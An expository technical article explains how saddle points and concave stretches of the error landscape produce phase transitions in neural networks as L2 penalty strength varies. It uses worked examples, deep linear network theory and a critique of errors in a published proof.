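# Saddle points of the error landscape as the origin of phase transitions in neural network training

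## Error landscapes, saddle points and phase transitions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the function's outputs match a set of examples. Plotting the error, or mismatch, for every possible setting of the weights gives a surface called the error landscape, and training moves downhill on it. Researchers study the shape of this surface partly because it may explain why networks sometimes gain or lose an ability all at once.

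In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Licha and Wiesner (2025) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. They then retrained it repeatedly, penalising large weights more heavily each time. Its accuracy fell in steps, with five pronounced drops, and at each one the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. By the end, the weights had shrunk almost to zero and the output no longer depended on the image.

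### Error, loss and gradient descent

The digit network has two hidden layers, meaning layers between the input and the output, with 128 units in each. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. The network has about 118,000 weights, denoted together by θ. The error E(θ) measures how badly the network with those weights fits the training data. The usual measure is the mean squared error for numerical predictions and the cross-entropy for classification. The cross-entropy grows as the network gives less probability to the right class.

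Training often minimises something slightly different, the loss:

L(θ) = E(θ) + β‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and β sets the strength of this weight penalty, known as L2 regularisation. Practitioners add it to discourage overfitting, where a network fits quirks of the training examples that do not recur in new data. When β = 0, the loss equals the error. Raising β changes the loss landscape but not the error landscape, which depends only on the data and the architecture.

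A penalty alone does not produce steps. Suppose a model has a single weight w and the error (w − 1)². With the penalty added, the loss is lowest at w = 1/(1 + β), so the best weight falls continuously from 1 to 1/2 as β goes from 0 to 1. The best weights also change continuously for any other smooth convex error, meaning one shaped like a single bowl. The steps in the digit experiment must therefore come from an error that is not bowl-shaped, or from the training procedure.

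The standard training procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step opposite the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and theorists often study the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow. In practice, each step uses a gradient computed from a small random batch of examples, so its direction is always slightly wrong. This mini-batch noise grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) treats the ratio of learning rate to batch size as an effective temperature.

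### Minima, strict saddles and higher-order saddles

Gradient descent stops only at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. The kind of critical point depends on how the surface curves around it, which is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and the matching eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. If every eigenvalue is positive, the point is a local minimum. If the surface rises in some directions and falls in others, the point is a saddle point, and a saddle with at least one negative eigenvalue is a strict saddle.

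Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) explain in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that, near a critical point, gradient descent moves along each eigenvector by an amount proportional to the eigenvalue times the distance from the critical point in that direction. Near a saddle, it therefore moves in the right direction, but slowly. For example, the function x² − y² has a saddle at the origin, where its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. After ten steps, the function has fallen from 1 to about 0.01. For the next fifteen, it stays within about 0.01 of zero, and someone watching only its value could think the search had finished. The growing y² term then pulls the value down, and by step 38 it is below −1. A stretch of training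 in which the loss hardly changes, like those fifteen steps, is called a plateau.

The function xyz has a different kind of saddle at the origin. Its gradient and Hessian are both zero there, but the function still decreases as t grows from zero along the line (t, t, −t), where it equals −t³. This is a higher-order saddle, meaning that the descent shows only in third or higher derivatives. Gradient flow takes far longer to escape it, with t needing 999 units of time to grow from 0.001 to 1, while y in the first example needs about 3.5.

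A weight penalty also affects the two kinds of saddle differently. If β(x² + y²) is added to x² − y², the origin remains a saddle as long as β is below 1. Adding β(x² + y² + z²) to xyz makes the origin a local minimum for any β > 0.

### Deep linear networks

Most exact results on this subject concern deep linear networks, a simplified model with no activation function. Each layer only multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so the output is W⁽ⁿ⁾…W⁽¹⁾x. A single matrix W could compute the same function, but the extra layers change the error landscape.

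A network with one input, one output and two weights, a and b, is enough to show the change. If the network should reproduce its input, the error is (ab − 1)². This error is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at the origin, halfway between them, so the landscape is not a bowl. Near the origin the error is roughly 1 − 2ab, which falls along a = b and rises along a = −b, so the origin is a strict saddle. With a third layer, whose weight is c, the error near the origin is roughly 1 − 2abc, and the saddle is higher-order.

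Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that for a deep linear network of any depth and width with squared error, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle. Saddles where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue occur only in networks with more than one hidden layer. Without a penalty term, such a network therefore has no poor local minima to get stuck in, and only saddles can delay its training.

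The saddles are easiest to interpret in a linear network with two inputs and two outputs. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the first output varies with the first input with covariance 0.9, and the second output varies with the second input with covariance 0.4. The singular values of the input-output covariance matrix are then 0.9 and 0.4. Each singular value, here called a feature strength, η, measures how strongly one direction in the data predicts the output. A network that has learned only the first relation computes a matrix W of rank 1, and learning the second raises the rank to 2, so the rank equals the number of features learned. The best rank-1 solution is a saddle. To learn the second relation, both weight matrices must acquire new entries together. A small change to only one of them leaves their product unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

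In mathematics, a "basin" is usually the set of starting points from which descent leads to one particular minimum. By that definition, a surface whose only minima are global has no intermediate basins. Papers on these transitions use the word more loosely, for a region of weight settings with similar accuracy, bordered by a saddle or a concave (downward-curving) stretch of the surface. In a linear network, the floor of an intermediate basin is itself a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the error still decreases in some direction.

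### Phase transitions

The vocabulary for sudden change comes from physics. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, summarise the textbook account, in which an order parameter, a single quantity that characterises the state of the whole system, changes abruptly when a control parameter such as temperature crosses a threshold. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, as density does when water boils. In a second-order transition, it grows continuously from zero, as magnetisation does when iron cools, and its graph has a kink at the threshold.

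For a neural network, the control parameter is β, and the loss takes the place of the energy. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) uses the singular values of W as order parameters. Each is zero until the network learns the corresponding feature, and positive afterward. As β falls past a critical value, a singular value rises smoothly from zero in a second-order transition and jumps in a first-order transition.

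In a first-order transition, the loss can have two separate minima at the same β. They are equally low at one value of β, the equal-loss point, and beyond it the second minimum is the lowest. Passing this point does not by itself move a network out of the first minimum. The network is then in a metastable state, a local minimum that is not the lowest one, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point. In annealing, experimenters change β in small steps and start each training run from the weights of the last. The results can then show hysteresis, meaning that they depend on the direction in which β changes. As β increases, the network can keep its features well past the equal-loss point, and as β decreases, it can fail to regain them until β is well below that point.

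How long a metastable state lasts depends on noise. Mini-batch noise can occasionally push a network over the rise between two minima, as heat does for molecules. "Zero temperature", a phrase that recurs in this literature, means that there is no such noise, so the network follows the gradient exactly and stays in whatever minimum it reaches. At ordinary temperatures, a perfectly sharp transition requires an infinitely large system. Ladewig and colleagues point out that a finite system can have one at zero temperature, because the transition depends only on which minimum is lowest or whether a given minimum still exists.

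Hong and Hong cite a warning from a review by Bahri and colleagues that deep learning operates far from thermal equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor for a qualitative change of regime. The warning applies most strongly to a network in the middle of training. When researchers train a network to convergence at each β and compare the end points, the transition is a property of a function's minima, and the term is close to literal.

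### Transitions in penalty strength and in training time

Two different experiments produce graphs with sudden steps, and the graphs are easy to confuse. In the digit experiment, the horizontal axis is β and each point represents a network at the end of its training. A step means that two neighbouring values of β lead to very different trained networks.

In the other experiment, the horizontal axis is training time. The experiment follows one network at a fixed value of β, often zero, and a step means that the network's error fell quickly after a plateau. Theorists call one such pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which training lingers near one saddle after another and the error drops quickly in between. Another sudden change during training is grokking, in which a network abruptly starts to perform well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first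 reported grokking in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

Both graphs may reflect the same error surface. Ladewig and colleagues call the transitions in β a static analogue of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, since in deep linear networks both arise from the same saddles of the error. But the mechanisms differ because the penalty turns some of those saddles into true local minima. A network near a saddle of the unpenalized error can already descend and needs only time to escape, whereas a network in one of these minima needs either noise or a change in β. An experiment that varies β therefore cannot by itself establish why a training run stalled.

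### History of the idea

The study of these surfaces began with linear networks. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) completely describes the error landscape of a network with one linear hidden layer. The landscape has a single minimum, up to equivalent settings of the weights. This minimum corresponds to the leading principal components, the directions that account for most of the variation in the data. All other critical points are saddles. In a separate paper, Baldi noted that saddles at lower error are harder to leave because fewer directions lead down from them.

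Fukumizu and Amari studied nonlinear networks in a 2000 paper on local minima and plateaus. Ladewig and colleagues cite it for the observation that the error landscape of a wide network contains the critical points of narrower ones, so the best solution for a small network is also a critical point for a larger one. This gives the landscape a hierarchy even without an added penalty.

For a long time, though, many practitioners regarded poor local minima as the main obstacle to training. Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that saddles are a greater obstacle. They reasoned from random functions of many variables, where a critical point is a local minimum only if the curvature is positive in every direction. The chance of that shrinks exponentially as the number of variables grows, except at error levels close to the lowest. They then located critical points of a small network trained on reduced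 versions of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found, as predicted, that critical points with higher error had a larger share of directions leading down. This suggests that saddles are common, but not whether any of them separates one level of ability from the next.

In *Zeroth, first, and second-order phase transitions in deep neural networks*, Ziyin and Ueda (2023) made the link to phase transitions. They proved that the competition between error and penalty produces a transition at the onset of learning, the value of β above which all the trained network's weights are zero. The transition is second-order with one hidden layer and first-order with more.

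A group at the University of Potsdam then looked below the onset. In *Geometry of Learning*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) found two transitions when a network had two outputs to predict and one when it had a single output. On MNIST they found the onset and four more transitions. In the regression tasks, the curvature of the error landscape changed at the same values of β, which they interpreted as the edge of a basin. They cautioned that the notion of a basin should be taken "with a grain of salt", since they had followed only one path, from the best solution they could find to the origin. The December 2025 paper with Cardozo Licha attributed the transitions to saddle points, and two papers from 2026 added an account of grokking and an exact theory for deep linear networks. Because these papers share authors and methods, independent results such as Kawaguchi's theorem are important in judging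 them.

### The saddle-point account

In the explanation that came out of this work, the training data determine the error landscape. Each feature that a network can learn from the data adds a lower region, so the surface descends through nested basins from the trivial network at the origin to the best fit. A saddle point or a concave stretch separates each basin from the next. As β rises, the penalty pulls the trained network back towards the origin, and its accuracy changes abruptly when it crosses one of these boundaries. When β stays fixed and training starts from small weights, the network meets the boundaries in the opposite order, slowing down near each saddle and then dropping into the next basin. Ersoy and colleagues write that saddle points "universally" govern the transitions that occur as β rises, but they leave to further work how the path under a rising penalty relates to the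 path of an ordinary training run.

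## How a weight penalty turns a concave stretch of the error into a jump

Ersoy and colleagues base their account on a short geometric argument about concave stretches of the error. The argument doesn't rely on any facts about digits or layers. A network with one weight shows how it works and what it requires.

### One weight

Call the weight r and take it to be positive, so that r is also the distance from the origin. The loss is E(r) + βr². In their 2025 paper, Ersoy and Wiesner picture the penalty as a force that pulls the network towards the origin. The force has strength 2βr, and training ends where it balances the slope of the error:

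E′(r) + 2βr = 0, or β = −E′(r)/(2r)

Suppose that the error falls steadily from the origin to the best fit. Then E′(r) is negative in between, and every r in this range is a stationary point of the loss for exactly one positive β. The network can stay there only if the loss curves upward, so E″(r) + 2β must be positive. If this sum is negative, the stationary point is a maximum, and even a small disturbance moves the network away from it.

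Inserting the value of β turns the sum into E″(r) − E′(r)/r. Because E′(r) is negative, the second term adds a positive amount, so the point is unstable only if the error is concave enough that E″(r) is below −|E′(r)|/r.

The following error has a stretch that meets this condition:

E(r) = ¼(r² − 1)²(r² − 3)² − r² + 3.18

The error falls from 5.43 at the origin to about zero at r = 1.82, without flattening anywhere in between. It is concave between r = 1.17 and r = 1.63. From 1.19 to 1.61 it is concave enough to make the stationary points unstable, so no trained network can settle there, whatever the value of β. The table shows where one can settle.

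| β | r² at the minima of the loss | Lowest minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 and 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 1.0 | 1 and 3 | tie |
| 1.2 | 0.91 and 2.88 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The two minima have equal loss at β = 1. At that point, the error is 0.18 at the larger weight and 2.18 at the smaller one, so a network that always occupied the lowest minimum would suddenly fit the data much worse as β rose past 1.

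An annealed network without noise stays in the outer minimum beyond this point. As β rises, that minimum and the maximum next to it approach each other until they meet and vanish at β = 1.385, in a saddle-node bifurcation. Only then does the network jump inward. When β falls again, the network jumps back at 0.615, where the inner minimum vanishes in the same way. Ersoy and Wiesner distinguish the equal-loss point from the bifurcation in their 2026 paper on grokking, but the December 2025 paper does not, which matters when checking its proof.

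The example's error is also concave between the origin and r = 0.53, but this stretch causes no jump because the downward curvature there is less than |E′(r)|/r. As β rises further, the weight shrinks smoothly through this range and reaches zero at β = 7, in a second-order transition.

### The lowest error at each weight norm

A real network has many weights and no single r, but the problem still reduces to one curve. Let s be the squared weight norm, ‖θ‖², and let e(s) be the lowest error that any network with that squared norm can reach. All networks with the same s pay the same penalty, so the best of them is the one with the lowest error. Hence

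min L(θ) = min over s of [e(s) + βs]

On a graph of e against s, points with equal loss lie on a straight line of slope −β. To minimise the loss, slide this line up from below until it touches the curve. A larger β makes the line steeper, and the point of contact moves left, towards smaller weights. If the curve is convex, the point of contact moves without gaps. If the curve bulges upward somewhere, then at one value of β the line touches it on both sides of the bulge, and the solution jumps from one side to the other. The critical β is minus the slope of this common tangent:

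β* = [e(s₁) − e(s₂)] / (s₂ − s₁)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the smaller and larger squared norms of the two tied solutions. The formula divides the increase in error at the jump by the decrease in squared norm. In the one-weight example, this gives (2.18 − 0.18)/(3 − 1) = 1. The earlier stability condition is the same criterion in another form, since E″(r) − E′(r)/r has the same sign as e″(s).

Physicists have long used this construction for ordinary phase transitions, with the energy of a system in place of s. Costeniuc, Ellis and colleagues explain in *Generalized canonical ensembles and ensemble equivalence* that a system with a first-order transition skips an interval of energies as its temperature changes. The slope of the straight line that bridges the interval sets the critical temperature.

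Seoane and Solé (2015), in *Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions*, apply the geometry to any two competing goals. In one example, links join points on a circle, and the links should be cheap but also keep the paths between points short. As the relative weight λ of the two goals changes, a cavity in the trade-off curve produces a jump at λ ≈ 0.34. The curve also ends abruptly at the design that links every pair of points, which produces a second-order transition at λ ≈ 0.59. The onset of learning in the one-weight example is the same kind of second-order transition. The curve e(s) stops at s = 0 with a slope of −7, so for any β above 7 the line touches only the end point.

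The solution jumps wherever e(s) is concave. It also jumps across a straight stretch, as *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) notes for the physical case, because all solutions along it are equally good at the critical value. A jump over a concave stretch skips solutions on either side of it too. In the example, e(s) is concave only between s = 1.42 and s = 2.58, but the lowest minimum skips everything from 1 to 3. The solutions in the outer parts of that gap are metastable, and annealing can reach them.

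The lowest minimum can also skip a basin. If the curve dips between two bulges but the dip stays above the line joining its neighbours, the networks in it don't have the lowest loss at any β. *A multiobjective optimization approach to statistical mechanics* (2013) describes the extreme case, in which the trade-off curve is concave throughout and the optimum jumps straight from one end to the other. The number of equal-loss transitions is therefore a lower limit on the number of basins.

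The lowest loss never jumps as β changes. For each fixed s, e(s) + βs is a straight line in β, and the minimum over a family of straight lines is continuous, with at most kinks. Ersoy and colleagues describe discontinuities in the loss as well as in the error. The loss can jump if a network stays in its old minimum past the equal-loss point, so a visible break in the loss curve is a sign of hysteresis. In the example, the network's loss drops by 0.75 when the outer minimum vanishes at β = 1.385.

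### Errors in the published proof

The December 2025 paper derives its result from two equations, and both have problems. In one of them, Ersoy and colleagues write the Hessian of the loss as the Hessian of the error plus β times the identity matrix. With the penalty they define, the added term should be 2β, because the second derivative of βr² is 2β, and this mistake shifts predictions by a factor of two. At the origin of the one-weight example, the error has curvature −14, so the origin becomes a minimum when 2β reaches 14, at β = 7. This agrees with the direct calculation, whereas the published Hessian would put the onset at β = 14. Ladewig and colleagues, from the same group, have the correct factor. In networks with two or more hidden layers, they find a curvature of exactly 2β in the directions the network has not yet used.

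The penalty term in this equation adds a positive number to every eigenvalue, which can only weaken or remove negative curvature. The paper says that this term turns a direction of negative curvature in the error into a saddle of the loss, but the saddle comes from the gradient of the penalty, which cancels the slope of the error at a point where the error already curves downward. That point becomes stationary, and it is a saddle only if the downward curvature of the error exceeds 2β in some direction while the loss curves upward in others.

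The second equation is meant to give the β at which two minima have the same loss. For a penalty centred on the origin, it reads

β = −∇E(θ)·θ / (2‖θ‖²)

This formula comes from multiplying the stationarity condition, ∇E(θ) + 2βθ = 0, by θ and solving for β. Every fully trained network therefore satisfies it at the β used to train it. In the example, a network trained at β = 0.5 has r² = 3.19, and the formula gives 0.5, although the tie occurs at β = 1. Locating a tie between two networks requires a formula that includes both, such as the common-tangent formula, which compares their errors and norms.

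According to a footnote in the paper, the observed transition typically occurs at a larger β than the formula gives, depending on the learning rate, the algorithm and the starting point. As the example shows, a rising penalty delays the jump beyond the equal-loss point, but the β given by the published formula is not that point.

The central conclusion still holds despite these errors, and it can be proved from the curve e(s). Suppose that the best network at each norm changes smoothly with s, and that e(s) is concave at some s. If β = −e′(s), the best network at that norm is a stationary point of the loss. Moving along the family of best networks in either direction lowers the loss, because e″(s) is negative. Moving to a different network with the same norm cannot lower it, because this one has the lowest error at that norm. The point is therefore a saddle of the loss, with a single direction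 of negative curvature. Ladewig and colleagues find the same relation in deep linear networks, where a maximum of the loss as a function of the singular values alone is a saddle of the full loss.

However, the best network need not change smoothly with the norm. Two valleys of the error may lead away from the origin in different directions, one with lower error at small norms and the other with lower error at large norms. At the norm where their errors cross, e(s) has a corner that points upward, and the solution jumps even if neither valley has a concave stretch along its floor. A barrier in the loss still separates the two minima. If the loss is smooth and the minima are isolated, then by the mountain pass theorem the highest point on the easiest route between them is a stationary point, typically a saddle. A first-order transition is therefore good evidence of a saddle in the loss, but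 weaker evidence of the concave boundary that Ersoy and colleagues place in the error.

### Saddles of the loss and saddles of the error

The argument does not imply that the unpenalised error has a saddle. If we add to the example a second weight q that contributes q² to the error, the loss at β = 1 has a saddle at r = √2, q = 0. The error has a slope of −2.8 in the r direction at that point, so the point is not a critical point of the error. The error has no critical point anywhere between the origin and the best fit.

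If the same network trained with no penalty, its weight would pass through the region of the jump without slowing down, because the slope of the error is steeper than 1.4 everywhere between r² = 1 and r² = 3. A graph against β can therefore show a jump where a training run has no plateau.

The error of a deep linear network has saddles, and a weight penalty turns some of them into local minima of the loss. The barriers are different saddles, which exist only in the loss. In the three-weight network with error (abc − 1)², the origin is one of these minima. The barrier lies at a = b = c = t, where t is the smaller positive solution of t(1 − t³) = β, and the error is not flat at that point. As β shrinks to zero, so does t, and the barrier merges with the origin.

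One can test whether a given transition reflects a saddle of the error by following the saddle of the loss as β falls. If it persists to β = 0 and its weights stay finite, it must end at a critical point of the error, because the gradient of the penalty vanishes in that limit. In the one-weight example, the barrier disappears at β = 0.615, so it does not lead to a critical point of the error. Ersoy and colleagues looked for negative curvature at a transition in the digit network, but negative curvature alone does not establish a saddle of the error, because the gradient of the error must also vanish.

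### Rescaling and the meaning of weight norm

The construction measures networks by their weight norm, which can differ between networks that compute the same function. The clearest case is a network with the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged but can greatly change quantities that depend on the weights.

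The way a network's weights encode a function affects training. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives an example in which two networks start with the same function but compute very different ones after a single step of gradient descent. Curvature, like distance, depends on the encoding. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) shows that changing the encoding can make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp. If distance and curvature are partly a matter of convention, basins defined by them might be too.

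For transitions in β, the penalty removes much of this objection. Among rescaled versions of a network, the one with the smallest norm has the lowest loss. If the output depends only on the product ab, for example, a² + b² is smallest when |a| = |b|. Ladewig and colleagues show that gradient flow with a penalty leads to such balanced solutions in deep linear networks, because any imbalance between neighbouring layers decays exponentially at a rate proportional to β. Each function the network can compute therefore has a definite lowest loss, and rescaling cannot move the equal-loss point.

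The objection still holds when β = 0. A ReLU or linear network that fits the data well can be rescaled to any larger norm without changing its error, so a picture of the error as concentric shells around the origin describes only the balanced networks. The objection applies less directly to the digit network, because its sigmoid activation function does not allow exact rescaling.

Even with a penalty, the barrier depends on how the architecture builds functions out of weights, as well as on the data. For example, when the task is to reproduce a single input, the output is w times the input and the error is (w − 1)². In a network with one weight, the penalty is βw². If w is the product of two weights, the lowest penalty for a given w is 2β|w|, and if it is the product of three, 3β|w|^(2/3). The data, the available functions and the error of each function are the same in all three cases. Yet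 as β rises, w shrinks without ever reaching zero in the one-weight network, reaches zero continuously at β = 1 in the two-weight network, and jumps to zero in the three-weight network.

### Which models the argument covers

Ersoy and colleagues tested only feed-forward networks, but they expect the mechanism to operate in "any sufficiently complex, nonconvex model space", including convolutional networks and transformers. The common-tangent argument supports part of this expectation. It does not depend on the layers, the activation functions, the type of error or the smoothness of the surface, so it applies to a transformer as well as to a model with a single weight.

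Whether the solution jumps depends on the shape of e(s), not on whether the error is convex in the weights. The two-weight network has a non-convex error with a saddle at the origin, but its curve, e(s) = (1 − s/2)² up to s = 2, is convex, and its solution never jumps. Whether e(s) has concave stretches, and how many, has to be established for each architecture and data set. The networks on either side of a concave stretch need not differ by a recognisable feature, such as the ability to identify a particular digit.

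The jump also depends on the form of the penalty. Costeniuc and colleagues prove that adding a suitable function of the energy can shrink or remove a first-order transition. A suitable function of the weight norm can do the same. In the one-weight example, replacing βr² with (r² − t)² pulls the squared norm towards a target t and gives the loss only one minimum for each t. As t falls, the network moves smoothly through the values of r² between 1 and 3 that it skipped under the βr² penalty, even though the error surface is the same.

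Ersoy and Wiesner also tried a different penalty in their 2025 paper. They trained a model similar to a variational autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a noisy internal code, and penalised the code for differing from pure noise, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probability distributions. On the same kind of synthetic data as before, the error again changed in steps, and they concluded that the transitions come from the error landscape and are not specific to L2 regularisation. The experiment shows that the same pattern can occur with a different penalty. But another penalty can remove a jump without altering the error, so a transition reveals the error's shape only along the path that the chosen penalty selects.

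## Exact theory for deep linear networks: one transition per feature

Whether a trained network jumps as β rises depends on e(s), the lowest error at each squared weight norm. This curve is unknown for most networks but known for deep linear networks with squared error, whose transitions Ladewig and colleagues derived for any depth and any number of inputs and outputs. Under some conditions on the data, each feature has its own critical value of β, so a network with three features to learn goes through three transitions.

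Their main example has three inputs and three outputs, all with variance 1. The inputs are uncorrelated with one another, and so are the outputs. The three feature strengths are η = 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3.

### The error without a penalty

The network multiplies its input by W = W⁽ⁿ⁾…W⁽¹⁾, the product of its n weight matrices. One hidden layer means n = 2, and two hidden layers mean n = 3. The mean squared error is

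E = tr(WΣₓₓWᵀ) − 2 tr(WΣₓᵧ) + tr(Σᵧᵧ)

Here Σₓₓ and Σᵧᵧ are the covariance matrices of the inputs and the outputs, Σₓᵧ holds the covariances between inputs and outputs, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The error depends on the data only through these three matrices, so two data sets that share them give a linear network the same error landscape.

In the example, a feature along which W has strength w contributes w² − 2ηw to the network's error. This contribution is lowest at w = η, where it equals −η². A network that ignores every feature has an error of 3, the total variance of the outputs. Learning the three features lowers the error by 0.90, 0.30 and 0.09.

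The error has a critical point wherever the network has learned each feature either completely or not at all. With three features, there are eight such combinations. The network with all three is the global minimum, with an error of about 1.71, and the other seven are saddles. For a given number of features, the saddle with the strongest ones has the lowest error that any network of that rank can reach. For example, the error is 2.10 at the saddle with only the strongest feature and 2.70 at the saddle with only the second strongest.

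### How the loss splits into separate potentials

The penalty balances neighbouring layers by shrinking the difference W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ᵀW⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ − W⁽ⁱ⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀ. Ladewig and colleagues report the decay rate as 2β, but their equations of motion give 4β, which matches the curvature they find in these directions.

Once the difference is zero, all n matrices have the same nonzero singular values. If one of these is σ, the corresponding singular value of the product W is σⁿ, which is the learned strength of the feature.

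The derivation also needs an alignment condition: the input directions that predict the outputs must coincide with the principal axes of the inputs. Uncorrelated inputs with equal variances always satisfy it. If the network's singular vectors also point along the features, the features no longer affect one another. The loss is then a constant plus one potential per feature:

L(σ) = κσ²ⁿ − 2ησⁿ + nβσ²

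Here κ, which is 1 in the example, is the variance of the inputs along the feature's direction. The first two terms are the feature's contribution to the error, with σⁿ in place of w. The last term is the penalty, and each of the n layers contributes βσ² to it. Gradient flow moves σ downhill on this potential at the rate dσ/dt = −L′(σ)/n.

In terms of the learned strength w = σⁿ, the penalty is nβw^(2/n), which generalizes the penalties for products of two and three weights. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) uses the same expression, summed over the singular values of W, for the smallest penalty at which a linear network can compute W. With one hidden layer, the penalty is 2βw and the reduction in error for small w is about 2ηw, so the penalty is larger if β exceeds η. With more hidden layers, the penalty has infinite slope at w = 0, so learning a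 little of a feature always adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. The total loss can fall below its value at w = 0 only if the network learns a substantial part of the feature.

### One hidden layer: a continuous transition

For n = 2, the potential is

L(σ) = κσ⁴ − 2(η − β)σ²

If β is at least η, this function has its minimum at σ = 0. If β is smaller, the minimum is at σ² = (η − β)/κ. As β falls below the critical value η, σ grows as the square root of η − β, and the learned strength, σ², grows linearly.

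The lowest value of the potential is −(η − β)²/κ below the critical point β = η and zero above it. Its slope is continuous at the critical point, but its second derivative jumps from −2/κ to zero, so the transition is second-order and the error has a kink there. In the example, the network loses its features one after another at β = 0.3, 0.55 and 0.95. At β = 0.5, the learned strengths are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.

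Training also slows down near each transition. At exactly β = η, the equation for σ becomes dσ/dt = −2κσ³, with the solution

σ(t) = σ₀ / √(1 + 4κσ₀²t)

At the critical value, β = η, with κ = 1 and σ starting at 1, σ takes about 25 units of time to fall to 0.1 and about 2,500 to fall to 0.01. On either side of the critical value, a small σ grows or decays exponentially at a rate of 2|η − β|, so the change takes longer as β approaches η. Physicists call this critical slowing down. It rounds off the kinks in an experiment that trains every network for the same amount of time.

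The highest of the critical values, the onset of learning, comes from earlier work on networks with a single output. Such a network has only one feature, whose strength is the length of the vector E[xy], the covariances between the inputs and the output. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, derived the best weights exactly. With one hidden layer, they found, the best weights are all zero if and only if

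‖E[xy]‖² ≤ γ₁γ₂

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the penalty strengths for the two layers. If both equal β, the condition is β ≥ η. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, the preprint of their 2023 paper, built on this threshold in their proof that the transition is second-order, and found the same square-root onset. Neither result needs the alignment condition. Ladewig and colleagues added the transitions below the onset, which exist only in networks with several outputs.

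### Two or more hidden layers: a jump

With n = 3 and κ = 1, the slope of the potential is zero at σ = 0 and wherever

β = ησ − σ⁴

As σ grows, the right-hand side rises from zero to a peak and returns to zero at σ³ = η, where the network has learned the feature completely. Every β below the peak therefore has two solutions. The larger one is a local minimum, the learned state. The smaller one is a maximum of the potential and forms the barrier between the learned state and zero. The two solutions meet at the peak, where σ³ = η/4 and

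β = 3(η/4)^(4/3)

Above this value the learned state no longer exists.

The learned state stops being the lowest minimum earlier than that. It has the same loss as σ = 0 when σ⁴ − 2ησ + 3β = 0. Inserting β = ησ − σ⁴ gives σ³ = η/2, and the equal-loss point is

β = (η/2)^(4/3)

At the transition, the learned strength of the best network drops from η/2 to zero. The common-tangent formula gives the same result, since losing the feature raises the error by ¾η² and lowers the squared norm by 3(η/2)^(2/3), a ratio of (η/2)^(4/3).

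For the three features of the example, the critical values are as follows.

| Feature strength η | One hidden layer: transition | Two hidden layers: equal-loss point | Two hidden layers: learned state vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.371 | 0.441 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.080 | 0.095 |

If a network with two hidden layers always occupied its lowest minimum, it would lose the weakest feature at β = 0.080 and the strongest at 0.371. A noiseless network that starts with all three features and follows a slowly rising β keeps each feature until that feature's learned state vanishes, at a β about 19 per cent higher. By then, the learned strength has shrunk to η/4, so the error jumps by 7/16 of η² instead of 3/4. Ladewig and colleagues simulated this procedure with 100,000 training examples, batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, and the results supported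 their predictions.

The theory also predicts that no value of β produces a stable network with a learned strength between zero and η/4, the interval in which e(s) is concave when there is a single feature.

Deeper networks jump further. For general n and κ, the equal-loss point is

β = η/(n − 1) × [(n − 2)η / ((n − 1)κ)]^((n−2)/n)

At the equal-loss point, the learned strength is (n − 2)/(n − 1) of its value without a penalty, η/κ, or one half for n = 3 and two thirds for n = 4. As n increases, the learned state persists further past this point, up to 1.4 times the equal-loss β for n = 4 and 2.9 times for n = 10. The equal-loss β falls towards zero, roughly as η²/(κn). Ziyin and Ueda proved that, in the limit of infinite depth, a network with a single output learns nothing at any positive penalty.

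For finite networks with two or more hidden layers, they had no formula for where the onset occurs. In their simulations it occurred near 0.45 with one hidden layer and near 0.15 with two. For η = 0.45, κ = 1 and no noise in the hidden units, the later formulas give an equal-loss point of 0.137 and a vanishing point of 0.163, on either side of the simulated two-layer value of about 0.15.

### Which saddles become minima

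A small penalty affects the eight critical points of the example in two ways. The table gives the result for two hidden layers.

| Features learned | Error without a penalty | Type of critical point with a small penalty |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.00 | local minimum |
| 0.95 | 2.10 | local minimum |
| 0.55 | 2.70 | strict saddle |
| 0.3 | 2.91 | strict saddle |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 1.80 | local minimum |
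| 0.95 and 0.3 | 2.01 | strict saddle |
| 0.55 and 0.3 | 2.61 | strict saddle |
| all three | 1.71 | global minimum |

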